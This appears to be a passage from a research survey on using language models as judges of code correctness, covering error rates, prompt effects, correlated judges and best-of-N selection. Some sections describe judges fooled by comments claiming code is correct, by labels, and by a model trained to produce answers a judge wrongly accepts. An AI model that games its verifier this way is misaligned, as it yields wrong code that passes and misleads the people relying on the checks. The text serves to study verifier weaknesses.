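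*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* (ICLR 2026) compares judges that predict correctness with models that write unit tests, and reports that both struggle on harder problems. Combining test writing with what the paper calls implicit verification worked better than either approach alone. Models also produced more accurate and varied test suites when each test built on the previous ones than when they wrote each test independently.

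A researcher can control for difficulty by grouping the incorrect programs by the share of tests they pass and reporting a false-positive rate for each group. The false-negative rate is measured on programs that pass every test, so the researcher can instead group those programs by how often their author's attempts at the task succeed.

### Calculating intervals over tasks

Because errors cluster by task, as they did in Zhang's audit, researchers usually calculate the interval with a bootstrap over tasks. They randomly draw, with replacement, as many tasks as the original sample had, include every program belonging to each drawn task, and recalculate the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Zhou used 10,000 repetitions in an experiment with 16 programs per problem. To compare two judges, researchers calculate the difference between their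 rates within each repetition, so that both rates are based on the same tasks.

The ranges printed with Zhou's main rates, such as 0.445 ± 0.037 for Qwen3-1.7B, are standard deviations across three sampling runs on the same 120 problems. They reflect random variation in sampling but not in the choice of problems. With about 70 wrong programs in a run, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around 0.445 runs from about 0.33 to 0.56.

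Small benchmarks give less precise estimates of the false-positive rate. QuixBugs, a collection of short algorithms with known defects, has 40 programs, so each buggy program the judge accepts raises the rate by 2.5 percentage points. A judge that accepts nine of the 40 has a measured false-positive rate of 22.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 38%.

### Judges that mostly reject correct programs

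Two studies by Jin and Chen found that judges erred mainly by rejecting correct programs. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), they showed three judges the reference solutions of HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs and asked whether each program met its requirement. The benchmarks supply these solutions as correct, so every rejection counted as an error.

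GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the HumanEval solutions when prompted for only a yes or no, 22.0% when also prompted for an explanation, and 11.0% when prompted for an explanation and a corrected program. The other judges' rates changed much less. From the shortest prompt to the longest, Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate fell from 59.1% to 53.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 78.0% to 67.0%.

Jin and Chen also tried a prompt that has the judge summarize what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two. GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the HumanEval solutions with this prompt. The study contained no incorrect programs, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The higher figure could therefore reflect better judgement or just greater leniency.

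The second study, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), tested five judges on a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 tasks from the same benchmarks. The table shows the judges' rates on HumanEval for the shortest and longest prompts.

| Judge | FPR, yes or no only | FNR, yes or no only | FPR, with explanation and fix | FNR, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
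| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | 5.5% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | 6.1% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 6.7% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 48.8% |

All five judges became stricter with the longer prompt, and each one's false negatives rose by more than its false positives fell. On MBPP, the longer prompt removed almost all of GPT-4o's 19 false positives but raised its false negatives from 184 to 451. A team that cannot tolerate wrong code might accept that, but for most of the extra rejections, people would be looking for bugs that don't exist.

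The pattern has exceptions. When Mistral had to explain its verdict but not supply a fix, it accepted more buggy HumanEval programs than before (14.6%) and rejected fewer correct ones (31.1%). With the shortest prompt, it accepted 40% of the buggy QuixBugs programs, so these judges don't always lean toward rejecting programs.

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 wrong rejections. In nearly half (48.2%), the judge claimed a fault in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain, 13.2% on a supposed boundary error, and 11.7% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

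They then built a filter that runs both the original program and the judge's proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and additional tests from GPT-4o. If the original passes and the fix changes nothing or breaks something, the filter overturns the rejection. The average false-negative rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. Since the filter runs the benchmark's own tests, this is evidence for running tests when they exist, but it doesn't show that a judge can read code any better.

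### Possible reasons for the disagreement

GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 60% of the wrong LiveCodeBench programs. The two results involve different judges and different kinds of bugs. Jin and Chen's HumanEval bugs were planted in correct solutions, while Zhou's wrong programs were a model's failed attempts.

An additional experiment by Crupi and colleagues suggests that how often a judge accepts incorrect programs depends heavily on whether the bugs were planted. They took 332 correct programs that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted, and used a tool to make a random change to each. Both judges rejected at least 88% of the altered programs. So GPT-4-turbo accepted at most 12% of the programs with planted bugs, compared with 50% of the Java methods and 35% of the Python functions whose bugs occurred naturally.

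Part of that success may come from a tendency to reject unusual code. The researchers also rewrote the same correct programs without changing their behavior, for instance by turning a for loop into a while loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java programs and 36% of the Python ones, although it had accepted all the originals. The experiment also began with programs that both judges had already assessed correctly, which probably made the planted bugs easier to find. Even so, the difference is large enough that the false-positive rate on planted bugs is a poor guide to the rate on a model's own mistakes. GPT-4o's HumanEval rates would give a precision of 93% on a pool like Zhou's, but there is little reason to expect that precision there.

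The prompts differ in whether the judge reasons before or after giving its verdict. Jin and Chen's longest prompt asks for the verdict first, then for an explanation and a fix if the verdict is "no". The explanation comes too late to inform the verdict, but asking for it may suggest to the judge that the code has a fault. With their comparison prompt, which puts the analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o accepted far more correct programs. Venkatkrishna and colleagues likewise found that reasoning before the answer helped their largest verifier. Its success on easy lists rose from 73% to 88% as they raised the reasoning limit during training from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. The over-rejection studies are therefore evidence against asking a judge to defend its verdict, but they provide little evidence about letting it reason first.

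The correct programs also differ. Jin and Chen used benchmark reference solutions, and GPT-4-turbo's 47% rejection rate suggests that judges may reject human-written code more often. Some of the rejections may be justified. If 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are faulty, as Gupta and Joshi report, they could account for up to 11 of the 26 points in GPT-4o's false-negative rate. Some MBPP tasks don't specify how to handle special cases, which could be one reason Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP programs but only 26.2% of those in HumanEval.

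Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B appears in both sets of results. It rejected 57.3% of the correct HumanEval programs under Jin and Chen's shortest prompt, and either 90% or 3% of Zhou's correct programs, depending on the wording. Even similar experiments give different rates. With a yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval reference solutions in the 2025 study and 26.2% in the 2026 one. A change in the exact prompt, the copy of the benchmark or the model behind the provider's service could have caused this difference.

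A researcher could separate these causes by testing one judge on the same tasks with both planted bugs and a model's own mistakes. The test would also include correct programs written by people and by models, and the researcher would change one part of the prompt at a time.

### The age of the judges

All the false-positive rates above come from small or older models. Zhou's code judges have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. None of these rates can be assumed to hold for the frontier models of late 2026. A stronger judge should catch more of the errors in a fixed set of programs, but it will often check programs written by a stronger model, whose remaining errors may be harder to find. Newer models are also not always better on every measure. In Jin and Chen's results with the yes-or-no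 prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same two error rates as the older GPT-4o on HumanEval and made more errors of both kinds on MBPP.

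## Which incorrect programs judges accept, and why the errors recur

A judge's false-positive rate doesn't show which incorrect programs it accepts. Many false positives are systematic errors, which depend on the task or on some property of the program and recur whenever that property does. A second reading, which would often correct a random error, is less likely to correct these. Researchers have linked them to how the code is presented, to mistakes that are hard to find without running the program, and to the candidate program's effect on the judge's reasoning.

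### Comments, variable names and unused code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested for an effect of presentation by changing programs' text while keeping their behavior the same. The programs were solutions that people had submitted to beginner-level programming contests. The study used 200 problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, for a total of 2,000 programs. The incorrect solutions gave wrong answers but had no compilation errors.

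The researchers removed all existing comments, then made six changes, one at a time. Four added a comment, one replaced the variable names with random letters, and one added a function that the program never calls. Six judges read each version alongside the task, reasoned step by step and gave a verdict. The table shows the share of incorrect Python programs that each of four judges accepted.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-70B |
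|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 36.5% | 19.3% | 16.5% |
| Comment declares the code correct | 49.0% | 48.2% | 34.7% | 41.9% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 44.6% | 48.2% | 31.0% | 18.1% |
| Comment implies an expert author | 39.2% | 39.8% | 18.7% | 16.5% |
| One unused function | 32.8% | 43.2% | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Comment implies a beginner | 29.0% | 32.2% | 13.2% | 15.1% |
| Comment describes a different task | 17.5% | 23.5% | 14.5% | 7.0% |

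A comment declaring the code correct raised false positives the most, more than doubling them for Llama-3.1-70B. A comment implying that an expert wrote the code had little effect. All four judges accepted more incorrect programs when the variables had random names, even though such names would make the code harder for a person to read. In a follow-up with Gemini, one-letter names made the judge stricter, while longer names made it more lenient, and the leniency increased with the length of the names.

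Adding one unused function to an incorrect program had no consistent effect on whether judges accepted it, but adding several did. Gemini accepted 50.3% of the incorrect Python programs with four unused functions and 53.4% of those with eight. The programs with eight were more than five times as long as the originals, and Moon and colleagues note that they can't separate the effects of length and apparent complexity.

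A comment describing a different task made the judges stricter. GPT-4o accepted fewer incorrect programs, but its acceptance of correct ones also fell, from 84.7% to 60.5%. It evidently treated the comment as evidence of what the code does, although comments don't affect how a program runs. None of the six changes covers the opposite case, in which a comment describes the required task but the code does something else. A code model could easily produce that combination, because it has the task description when it writes its comments.

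Most of these changes make a judge more or less willing to accept any program, correct or not. Adding a comment that the code was correct made GPT-4o accept 7.5 percentage points more of the correct Python programs and 12.1 points more of the incorrect ones. The same comment raised Llama-3.1-70B's acceptance of correct programs from 49.0% to 83.3%, so its overall accuracy improved even though its false-positive rate rose by 25 points. The comment would therefore look helpful in a study that reported only accuracy.

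Larger judges were not reliably more robust. The comment describing a different task changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average, compared with 16.1 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Having the judge write test cases before its verdict, without running them, helped somewhat. With this prompt, the comment declaring correctness raised Gemini's false-positive rate by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but Gemini also accepted only 63.8% of the unmodified correct programs, down from 79.7%. All these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so the effects may differ in current models.

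Gupta and Joshi also report studies in which judges accepted answers with no content at all.

### Labels attached to a candidate

*Bias in the Loop* kept the code unchanged and varied what the prompt said about it. Given one correct and one incorrect candidate for a CodeJudgeBench task, the judge had to choose the better one. Each test condition added one of eleven short notes to the prompt. A note might describe the first candidate as a refined revision and the second as the original draft. The two Qwen judges saw every pair in both orders, so the same description applied to the correct candidate in one run and the incorrect candidate in the other.

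The table shows how often these judges chose the first candidate on the code-generation tasks. When the first candidate was incorrect, the percentage is 100% minus the published accuracy.

| Note about the first candidate | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first is correct | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first is incorrect | Qwen3-4B, first is correct | Qwen3-4B, first is incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 56% | 68% | 25% |
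| Refined revision | 87% | 83% | 77% | 35% |
| Confident tone | 93% | 92% | 76% | 33% |
| Longer and more detailed | 30% | 28% | 58% | 20% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could barely tell correct from incorrect code even without a note about the candidates. When the note mentioned a confident tone, the model's choice depended almost entirely on the note. Qwen3-4B distinguished the candidates much better, but it gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs. When the note called the first candidate a refined revision, Qwen3-4B chose that candidate about ten percentage points more often, whether it was correct or incorrect. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders therefore stayed at about 71%, which does not show the note's effect.

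Both judges chose the first candidate less often when it was described as longer, but Gemini accepted programs more often when they actually were longer. A judge's reaction to a label therefore doesn't predict its reaction to the property itself.

A GPT model in the same study chose the correct candidate in 80% of code-generation pairs without a note, 89% when a note called the correct candidate refined, and 70% when a note called it longer. On the hard pairs, the figures were 60%, 75% and 46%. The researchers ran this judge only with the correct candidate first, so the increase may reflect a stronger preference for the labeled candidate rather than better judgement of code. Developers can leave such notes out of a prompt, but a system may add them unintentionally, for example by marking one patch as a revision of another.

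### Well-formed code with a semantic error

Many incorrect programs contain no misleading comments or labels. To check one without running it, a judge has to simulate it by choosing an input, following the variables through each step, and comparing the result with what the task requires. This takes much more work than recognizing a familiar and tidy solution. One list of four numbers is enough to expose the fault in the median function, but a program with nested loops may go through hundreds of intermediate values, and a single mistake in following them can hide the fault.

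Zhou argues that a reference-free judge scores how much an answer looks like a correct one. Well-formed code that runs but computes the wrong thing can therefore pass. This fits the earlier finding that judges detect planted bugs far more often than a model's own mistakes. A random change to a correct program often leaves something visibly out of place, while a model that misunderstands a task may write a coherent program for the wrong problem.

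In an experiment on math problems, Zhou trained a model to produce answers that a judge would accept, then examined the wrong answers the judge accepted. These were shorter on average than the wrong answers accepted before training, and they were cleanly structured, with the mistakes in the arithmetic. Length and formatting tricks therefore can't explain why the judge accepted them.

Qwen3-8B accepted about 95% of the correct LiveCodeBench programs and 26% of the incorrect ones. Its verdicts differed substantially between correct and incorrect programs, so Zhou's claim that judges score plausibility "not correctness" is too strong for these results. But correct programs usually look plausible too, and a judge could get much of this difference from plausibility without simulating the code. The audit did not measure plausibility separately, so it can't show how much plausibility and simulation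 each contributed.

### Anchoring on the shown candidate

A judge could solve the task itself and compare its solution with the candidate program, but the candidate is normally already in the prompt and can influence the judge's reasoning. Because of this influence, called anchoring, the judge may repeat the candidate's mistake while appearing to check the program.

Zhou derives a limit that helps to detect this. Suppose the judge produces its own final answer independently of the candidate and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong candidate only by giving the same wrong answer itself. If s is the judge's accuracy on the problems whose candidates are wrong, then:

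FPR = P(judge's answer matches the candidate | candidate is wrong) ≤ P(judge's answer is wrong | candidate is wrong) = 1 − s

An independent solver's false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. If a judge's false-positive rate is higher than its error rate, it did not answer independently of the candidate.

Zhou applied this to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them without seeing a candidate answer, so if it judged answers by solving each problem independently, it should accept at most 7% of wrong ones. Zhou then showed it wrong answers from a model that had trained against its verdicts. Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of them, even though it had been told to recompute each solution and reject when uncertain.

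Zhou also uses the excess over the limit, Δ = 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649, to calculate that at least 2Δ² = 0.84 nats (about 1.2 bits) of information passed from the candidate into the judge's answer. This calculation assumes that the judge solved the problem and then compared answers, but the judge may instead have approved the candidate without solving the problem. In both cases the verdict depended on the candidate, and the rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing.

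The limit doesn't apply directly to code, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. The judge would have to compare the outputs of its own program and the candidate on a set of inputs. An incorrect candidate could then pass even if the judge's program were right, because the inputs might not reveal the difference. If u is the share of incorrect candidates that match a correct program on every chosen input, the limit becomes:

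FPR ≤ (1 − s) + u

An independent solver for code therefore has the same problem of missing inputs as a test suite.

The limit is also uninformative for weak judges. About 30% of Qwen3-1.7B's LiveCodeBench programs passed the tests. If that share is its solving accuracy, its limit is about 70%, well above the 44.5% of incorrect programs it accepted. Its accuracy is probably lower on the problems it had already got wrong, which would raise the limit. The code audit therefore neither confirms nor rules out anchoring. The comments describing a different task are more direct evidence from code that a judge can follow misleading text, though that text was a comment, not a proposed answer.

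### Errors that several judges share

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. In the LiveCodeBench audit, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B read the same incorrect programs, and all three accepted 16.4% of them. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be the product of their false-positive rates:

0.445 × 0.600 × 0.257 = 0.069, or 6.9%

Of the incorrect programs that Qwen3-8B accepted, the other two judges both accepted about 64%, which is 2.38 times the 27% expected if the judges' errors were independent.

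The 16.4% comes from roughly 210 incorrect programs and has a 95% confidence interval of 12.2% to 22.0%. Two of the judges belong to the Qwen family, and one of them also wrote the programs, so some of the overlap may come from similar training. The only evidence that the overlap extends across families comes from Gemma.

Accepting a program only when all three judges accept it lowers the false-positive rate to 16.4%, from 25.7% for Qwen3-8B alone, but it also means rejecting every correct program that any one judge rejects. The judges' separate error rates imply that the panel rejects between 13% and 30% of correct programs, compared with 5% for Qwen3-8B alone. With Zhou's mix of correct and incorrect programs, precision would rise from 61% to between 65% and 70%, whereas it would have reached about 82% if the judges' errors were independent.

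A majority vote of these three judges could do worse than the best judge, Qwen3-8B. Even if their errors were independent, the vote would accept about 40% of the incorrect programs, because the two weaker judges can outvote Qwen3-8B.

Zhou explains the overlap with a simple model. Each incorrect program has some level of plausibility, s, and every judge becomes more likely to accept as s rises. Let q₁(s), q₂(s) and q₃(s) be the judges' acceptance probabilities at that level, and suppose they are independent once s is fixed. Averaged over all incorrect programs, the probability that all three accept is then at least the product of their separate rates:

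E[q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] × E[q₂(s)] × E[q₃(s)]

Suppose half of the wrong programs are obviously wrong and half are plausible, and each judge accepts 10% of the obvious ones and 80% of the plausible ones. Each judge's false-positive rate is then 45%. Three judges with fully independent errors would all accept 9% of the wrong programs, but three judges whose errors are independent only within each kind would all accept 26%. With nine judges, the shares would be under 0.1% and about 7%. If every judge always accepted the plausible half, the share would stay at 50% or more regardless of the number of judges.

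Zhou proves a similar result for any voting rule in which changing one judge's rejection to an acceptance can't make the panel reject. When every judge is almost certain to accept, the panel is too. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to the same signal, so it doesn't cover a panel that includes a verifier with other evidence, such as the result of running the program.

Outside code, judges' errors can overlap even more. A panel of one Qwen, one Llama and one Gemma judge unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong math answers from a model trained against a Qwen judge. The strictest of the three accepted 57% on its own.

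Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), as Gupta and Joshi summarize it in their survey, found that nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. This implies an average correlation of about 0.44 under the usual formula for equally correlated votes. The survey doesn't give a separate figure for code.

### Frontier judges and the errors of strong models

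A model that judges its own program may misread the task the same way both times. Zhang examined this in an exploratory test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, the two frontier models whose MBPP solutions were used to compare test suites. Programs that passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extra ones counted as false positives. Zhang used AUC to measure how well each judge separated these from programs that passed both sets. AUC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen program that passed both sets above a randomly chosen false positive, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

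| Judge | AUC on its own false positives | AUC on a small model's false positives |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.617 | 0.894 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.639 | 0.786 |

Both judges did only slightly better than chance on their own false positives, but the two columns use different programs, so the gap doesn't prove that a model is worse at spotting its own errors. Zhang had each judge read the other's programs too. On the same programs, the two judges' AUCs differed by 0.025 in one set and 0.048 in the other, and both confidence intervals included zero. The judges had trouble with the frontier models' programs regardless of which model had written them. The intervals are too wide to rule out a small effect of authorship, and Zhang calls the question unresolved.

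Errors in the labels may explain some of the low scores. The extra tests contain faults, and if they wrongly failed many of the frontier models' programs, a good judge would have no reason to rate those programs lower. About four fifths of the false positives came from tasks on which the same model had no good program for comparison, so the judges may partly have been recognizing tasks with weak tests rather than finding faults in particular programs.

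Zhang then told the judges who had written the code, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Saying that DeepSeek had written a program made DeepSeek relatively harsher on its own false positives (−0.043) and relatively more lenient on MiMo's (+0.063). The difference of −0.106 has a 95% interval of −0.178 to −0.035. The claim may have had a different effect when it was true, or the two sets of programs may have differed in some other way. Zhang detected no such effect for MiMo. Neither result suggests that these models favor their own work, and Crupi and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4-turbo had only a negligible preference for its own.

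The capability of the model that wrote the program seems to matter more. When Zhang tested judges on audited incorrect programs from two other small models, GPT-5.6 reached AUCs of 0.959 and 0.958, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 0.902 and 0.885. Ranking the programs by length alone gave 0.672 and 0.634. GPT-5.6 had worked with the study's code repository before, so DeepSeek's figures are more reliable evidence. Frontier judges can find many of a small model's mistakes by reading the code, even though they struggled with those of frontier models.

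The same pattern appears outside code. *Variation in Verification* (2026), a study of mathematics, knowledge and language reasoning, tested a judge on answers from increasingly strong generators. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected fell from 68% to 17%, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. This is likely because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are nearly correct, since Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that the author model's strength had only a small effect once they controlled for how close the mistakes were to being correct.

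### How the errors of tests and judges differ

A test suite accepts an incorrect program when none of the suite's inputs exposes the fault. The program's comments and variable names don't affect the result. Zhang describes these errors as task-specific and persistent, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. A gap in one task's tests doesn't help wrong programs pass on other tasks, so developers can repair the suites one at a time. The exception is a fault in the software that runs the tests, which could affect every task.

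A judge's errors depend on the program's text, so the same textual property can cause errors on unrelated tasks. For example, a comment declaring the code correct can be added to any program. Moon and colleagues measured nearly the same accuracy shift in each language, from 7.4 points in C++ to 8.0 in Python, averaged over all six changes and all judges. Adding a test input for one task doesn't correct such an error. Unlike a test result, a judge's verdict can also change with the prompt, though the difficulty of the task still matters.

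Judges and test suites accept incorrect programs for different reasons, so a judge can catch some of the programs that a test suite misses. How many it catches depends on which model wrote them. Zhang's false positives had all passed a weak test suite. DeepSeek-V4-Pro separated the small model's false positives from correct programs with an AUC of 0.894, so a judge would be a useful second check on that model's programs. For the frontier models' programs, the AUC was about 0.6, so running a judge after the tests would have removed few of the remaining errors without also rejecting many correct programs.

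## Choosing one program from many with a judge or with tests

Developers often have a model write many candidate programs for one task and let a verifier choose among them. In best-of-N, they sample N candidates and keep the one the verifier rates highest. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, they keep one of the accepted candidates at random. They can also sample one program at a time and stop when the verifier accepts one. More samples make it more likely that at least one candidate is correct, but they also give the verifier more chances to accept an incorrect one.

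### Why more samples don't remove false positives

Suppose that a share c of a model's programs for a task are correct, that the verifier's errors on different programs are independent, and that the model keeps writing programs until the verifier accepts one. On each attempt, there is a fixed chance that the verifier accepts a correct program and a fixed chance that it accepts an incorrect one, regardless of how many programs it has already rejected. The probability that an accepted program is correct, which is the verifier's precision, is therefore the same on the hundredth attempt as on the first.

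Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct program when the developer picks at random among the accepted ones:

success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts a given program, correct or not. The factor in brackets is the chance that it accepts at least one of the N programs. This factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate levels off at the verifier's precision. Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling.

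The table applies the formula to a judge and a test suite. The judge accepts 88% of correct programs and 44.5% of incorrect ones, as Qwen3-1.7B did when it judged its own LiveCodeBench programs. The test suite is hypothetical and accepts every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones.

| Verifier | Share of candidates that are correct | Success with 1 candidate | With 4 | With 16 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
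| Judge | 30% | 26% | 44% | 46% | 46% |
| Tests | 30% | 30% | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Judge | 2% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Tests | 2% | 2% | 7% | 20% | 29% |

On the harder task, there are 49 incorrect candidates for every correct one. Even tests that catch 95% of the incorrect candidates accept more incorrect programs than correct ones. About 24 of every 25 programs that the judge accepts are incorrect.

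The ceiling depends on the two error rates only through their ratio:

precision = c / (c + (1 − c) × r), where r = FPR / (1 − FNR)

If a verifier becomes half as likely to accept any program, correct or incorrect, its maximum success rate stays the same, but approaching it takes about twice as many samples. Extra sampling can therefore make up for false negatives but not for false positives. It also can't improve on a program the verifier has already accepted. In simulations by Iyengar on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate as using the whole budget and saved 5% to 25% of it.

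The ratio r also determines whether a majority vote among judges raises the ceiling. Iyengar compared one vote with nine, each from a judge drawn at random from a pool of eight. On MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems, nine votes accepted 5% more wrong answers and 3% more correct ones than a single vote, and success barely changed. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, nine votes accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, and success with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points. The comparison did not include code.

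### Weak models, hard tasks and the cost of a wrong program

An early statement of the ceiling came from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They asked whether a weak model can match a strong one if it keeps sampling until a program passes the tests. The original HumanEval and MBPP tests served as the verifier, and the extended EvalPlus tests supplied the reference labels. The weak model can't catch up, however many programs it writes, if

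P(strong model's program is correct) > P(weak model's program is correct, given that it passes the tests)

The right-hand side is the weak model's precision ceiling. For several models, this ceiling was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, because weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often.

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision. This share is lower for stronger models. Iyengar reused their programs to calculate the false-positive rate in the usual sense, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it is higher for stronger models. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but the two papers measure different quantities, so both results can hold. If Vicuna-7B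 got 10% of its programs right and GPT-4o got 85% right, about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o would write far fewer incorrect programs even though the tests accept a larger share of them.

The formula above applies to a single task. Over a set of tasks, however, accepted programs become less reliable as the number of attempts grows, because the verifier soon accepts a program for each easy task and later acceptances come mostly from the hard ones. The next table uses the invented test suite on a set of tasks where 30% of candidates are correct for half the tasks and 2% are correct for the other half.

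| Maximum number of attempts | Tasks with a correct program accepted | Tasks with a wrong program accepted | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4% | 79% |
| 4 | 40% | 13% | 75% |
| 16 | 55% | 29% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 59% | 41% | 59% |

In this example, the best limit is seven attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and zero if it does four times as much harm.

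Stroebl and colleagues ran the same calculation on real HumanEval programs. They counted 1 for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one, and gave 0 if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though they subtracted nothing for computing time. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. At lower penalties, it varied widely between models. As attempts increased, passing programs became unreliable quickly for Llama-3.1-70B and slowly for Code Llama, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference.

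The researchers assume that a program passing the extended tests is correct, and argue that any error in this assumption would only widen the gaps they found. That is true of bugs that the extended tests miss, but extended tests can also fail correct programs, as Zhang's audit of MBPP+ showed. This makes programs that passed the original tests look worse than they are. The researchers removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, but they kept tasks with only a few faulty tests. Some of the false positives they counted are therefore probably correct programs, though the ceiling doesn't depend on the exact count.

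### Sixteen candidates and a judge

Zhou tested best-of-N selection with a judge on the 120 LiveCodeBench problems from the audit described earlier. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, 1,920 in all, and then judged every one. Zhou calculated the selected programs' judge-truth gap, which is the judge's acceptance rate minus the tests' pass rate.

The gap between the judge's approval rate and the test pass rate was 0.20 with one candidate and 0.588 with 16 (95% confidence interval 0.506 to 0.669). With 16 candidates, the judge approved the selected program on about 88% of the problems, but the selected program passed the tests on only 29%, up from 27% with one candidate. Two further sets of programs gave similar gaps.

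The result is worse than the selection formula predicts. With 27% of the candidates correct and the judge's measured error rates, the formula gives a success rate of about 42%, but it assumes that every problem is equally hard. More likely, the model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Selection then helps little on the first kind, and on the second it can find only false positives. If a judge accepts 44.5% of incorrect programs independently, it will accept at least one of 16 incorrect programs more than 99.9% of the time. Iyengar found this pattern on CodeContests, where none of the three models ever solved most of the problems.

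Zhou also had other judges score the same 1,920 programs, some of them with both a strict and a lenient prompt.

| Judge | Gap with 16 candidates, strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | not tested |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.106 | +0.722 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | +0.155 |

As in the audit, Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts depended heavily on the prompt, and Zhou describes the two versions as differing by one word. The negative gap under the strict prompt means that Llama approved the selected programs less often than the tests did, not that the prompt selected better programs. The lenient prompt's gap of 0.722 is more informative. Because an acceptance rate can't exceed 1, at most 27.8% of the selected programs passed the tests. Choosing one of the 16 at random would have given about 27%.

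### Ranking patches by tests and by a learned score

A verifier that returns a score can rank programs that a yes-or-no verifier would all accept. As the number of candidate programs, N, grows, the selected program comes from a narrower range at the top of the scores. Iyengar shows that the success rate then approaches the share of correct programs in that range. That share can be well above the verifier's average precision if its highest scores are also its most accurate, or below it if some kind of wrong program gets the highest scores.

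In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared a score from tests with a score from a trained model on SWE-bench Verified. The 32-billion-parameter agent they trained resolved 34.4% of the issues with one attempt. When it made 26 attempts at each issue, at least one patch was correct for 64.4% of the issues, which is the most that any method of selection could resolve from these patches.

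The execution-based score came from two kinds of tests. The project's existing tests, called regression tests here, check that a patch doesn't break anything that worked before. A second agent, trained for the purpose, explored the repository and wrote a script of ten new tests meant to reproduce the issue. The score of patch k was:

test score(k) = number of new tests that patch k passes, if no other candidate does better on the regression tests, and 0 otherwise

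The other verifier was a reward model with 14 billion parameters. It read the issue, the agent's whole trajectory and the final patch, then turned the probabilities of YES and NO into a score, as SWE-RM does. The researchers trained it on 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful.

Selecting a program with either verifier gave better results than a single attempt, but adding more candidates soon stopped helping. The table shows the results for each verifier and for several combinations.

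| Method of selection | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 34.4% |
| Reward model | 42.8% |
| Regression tests and new tests | 43.7% |
| Reward model and regression tests | 47.4% |
| Reward model, regression tests and new tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect selection | 64.4% |

The full combination first keeps only the patches with the highest reward-model scores, then applies the regression tests, and then adds each remaining patch's reward-model score to the number of new tests it passes. Because the number of passed tests is a whole number and the reward-model score lies between 0 and 1, the reward-model score only breaks ties between remaining patches that pass the same number of new tests.

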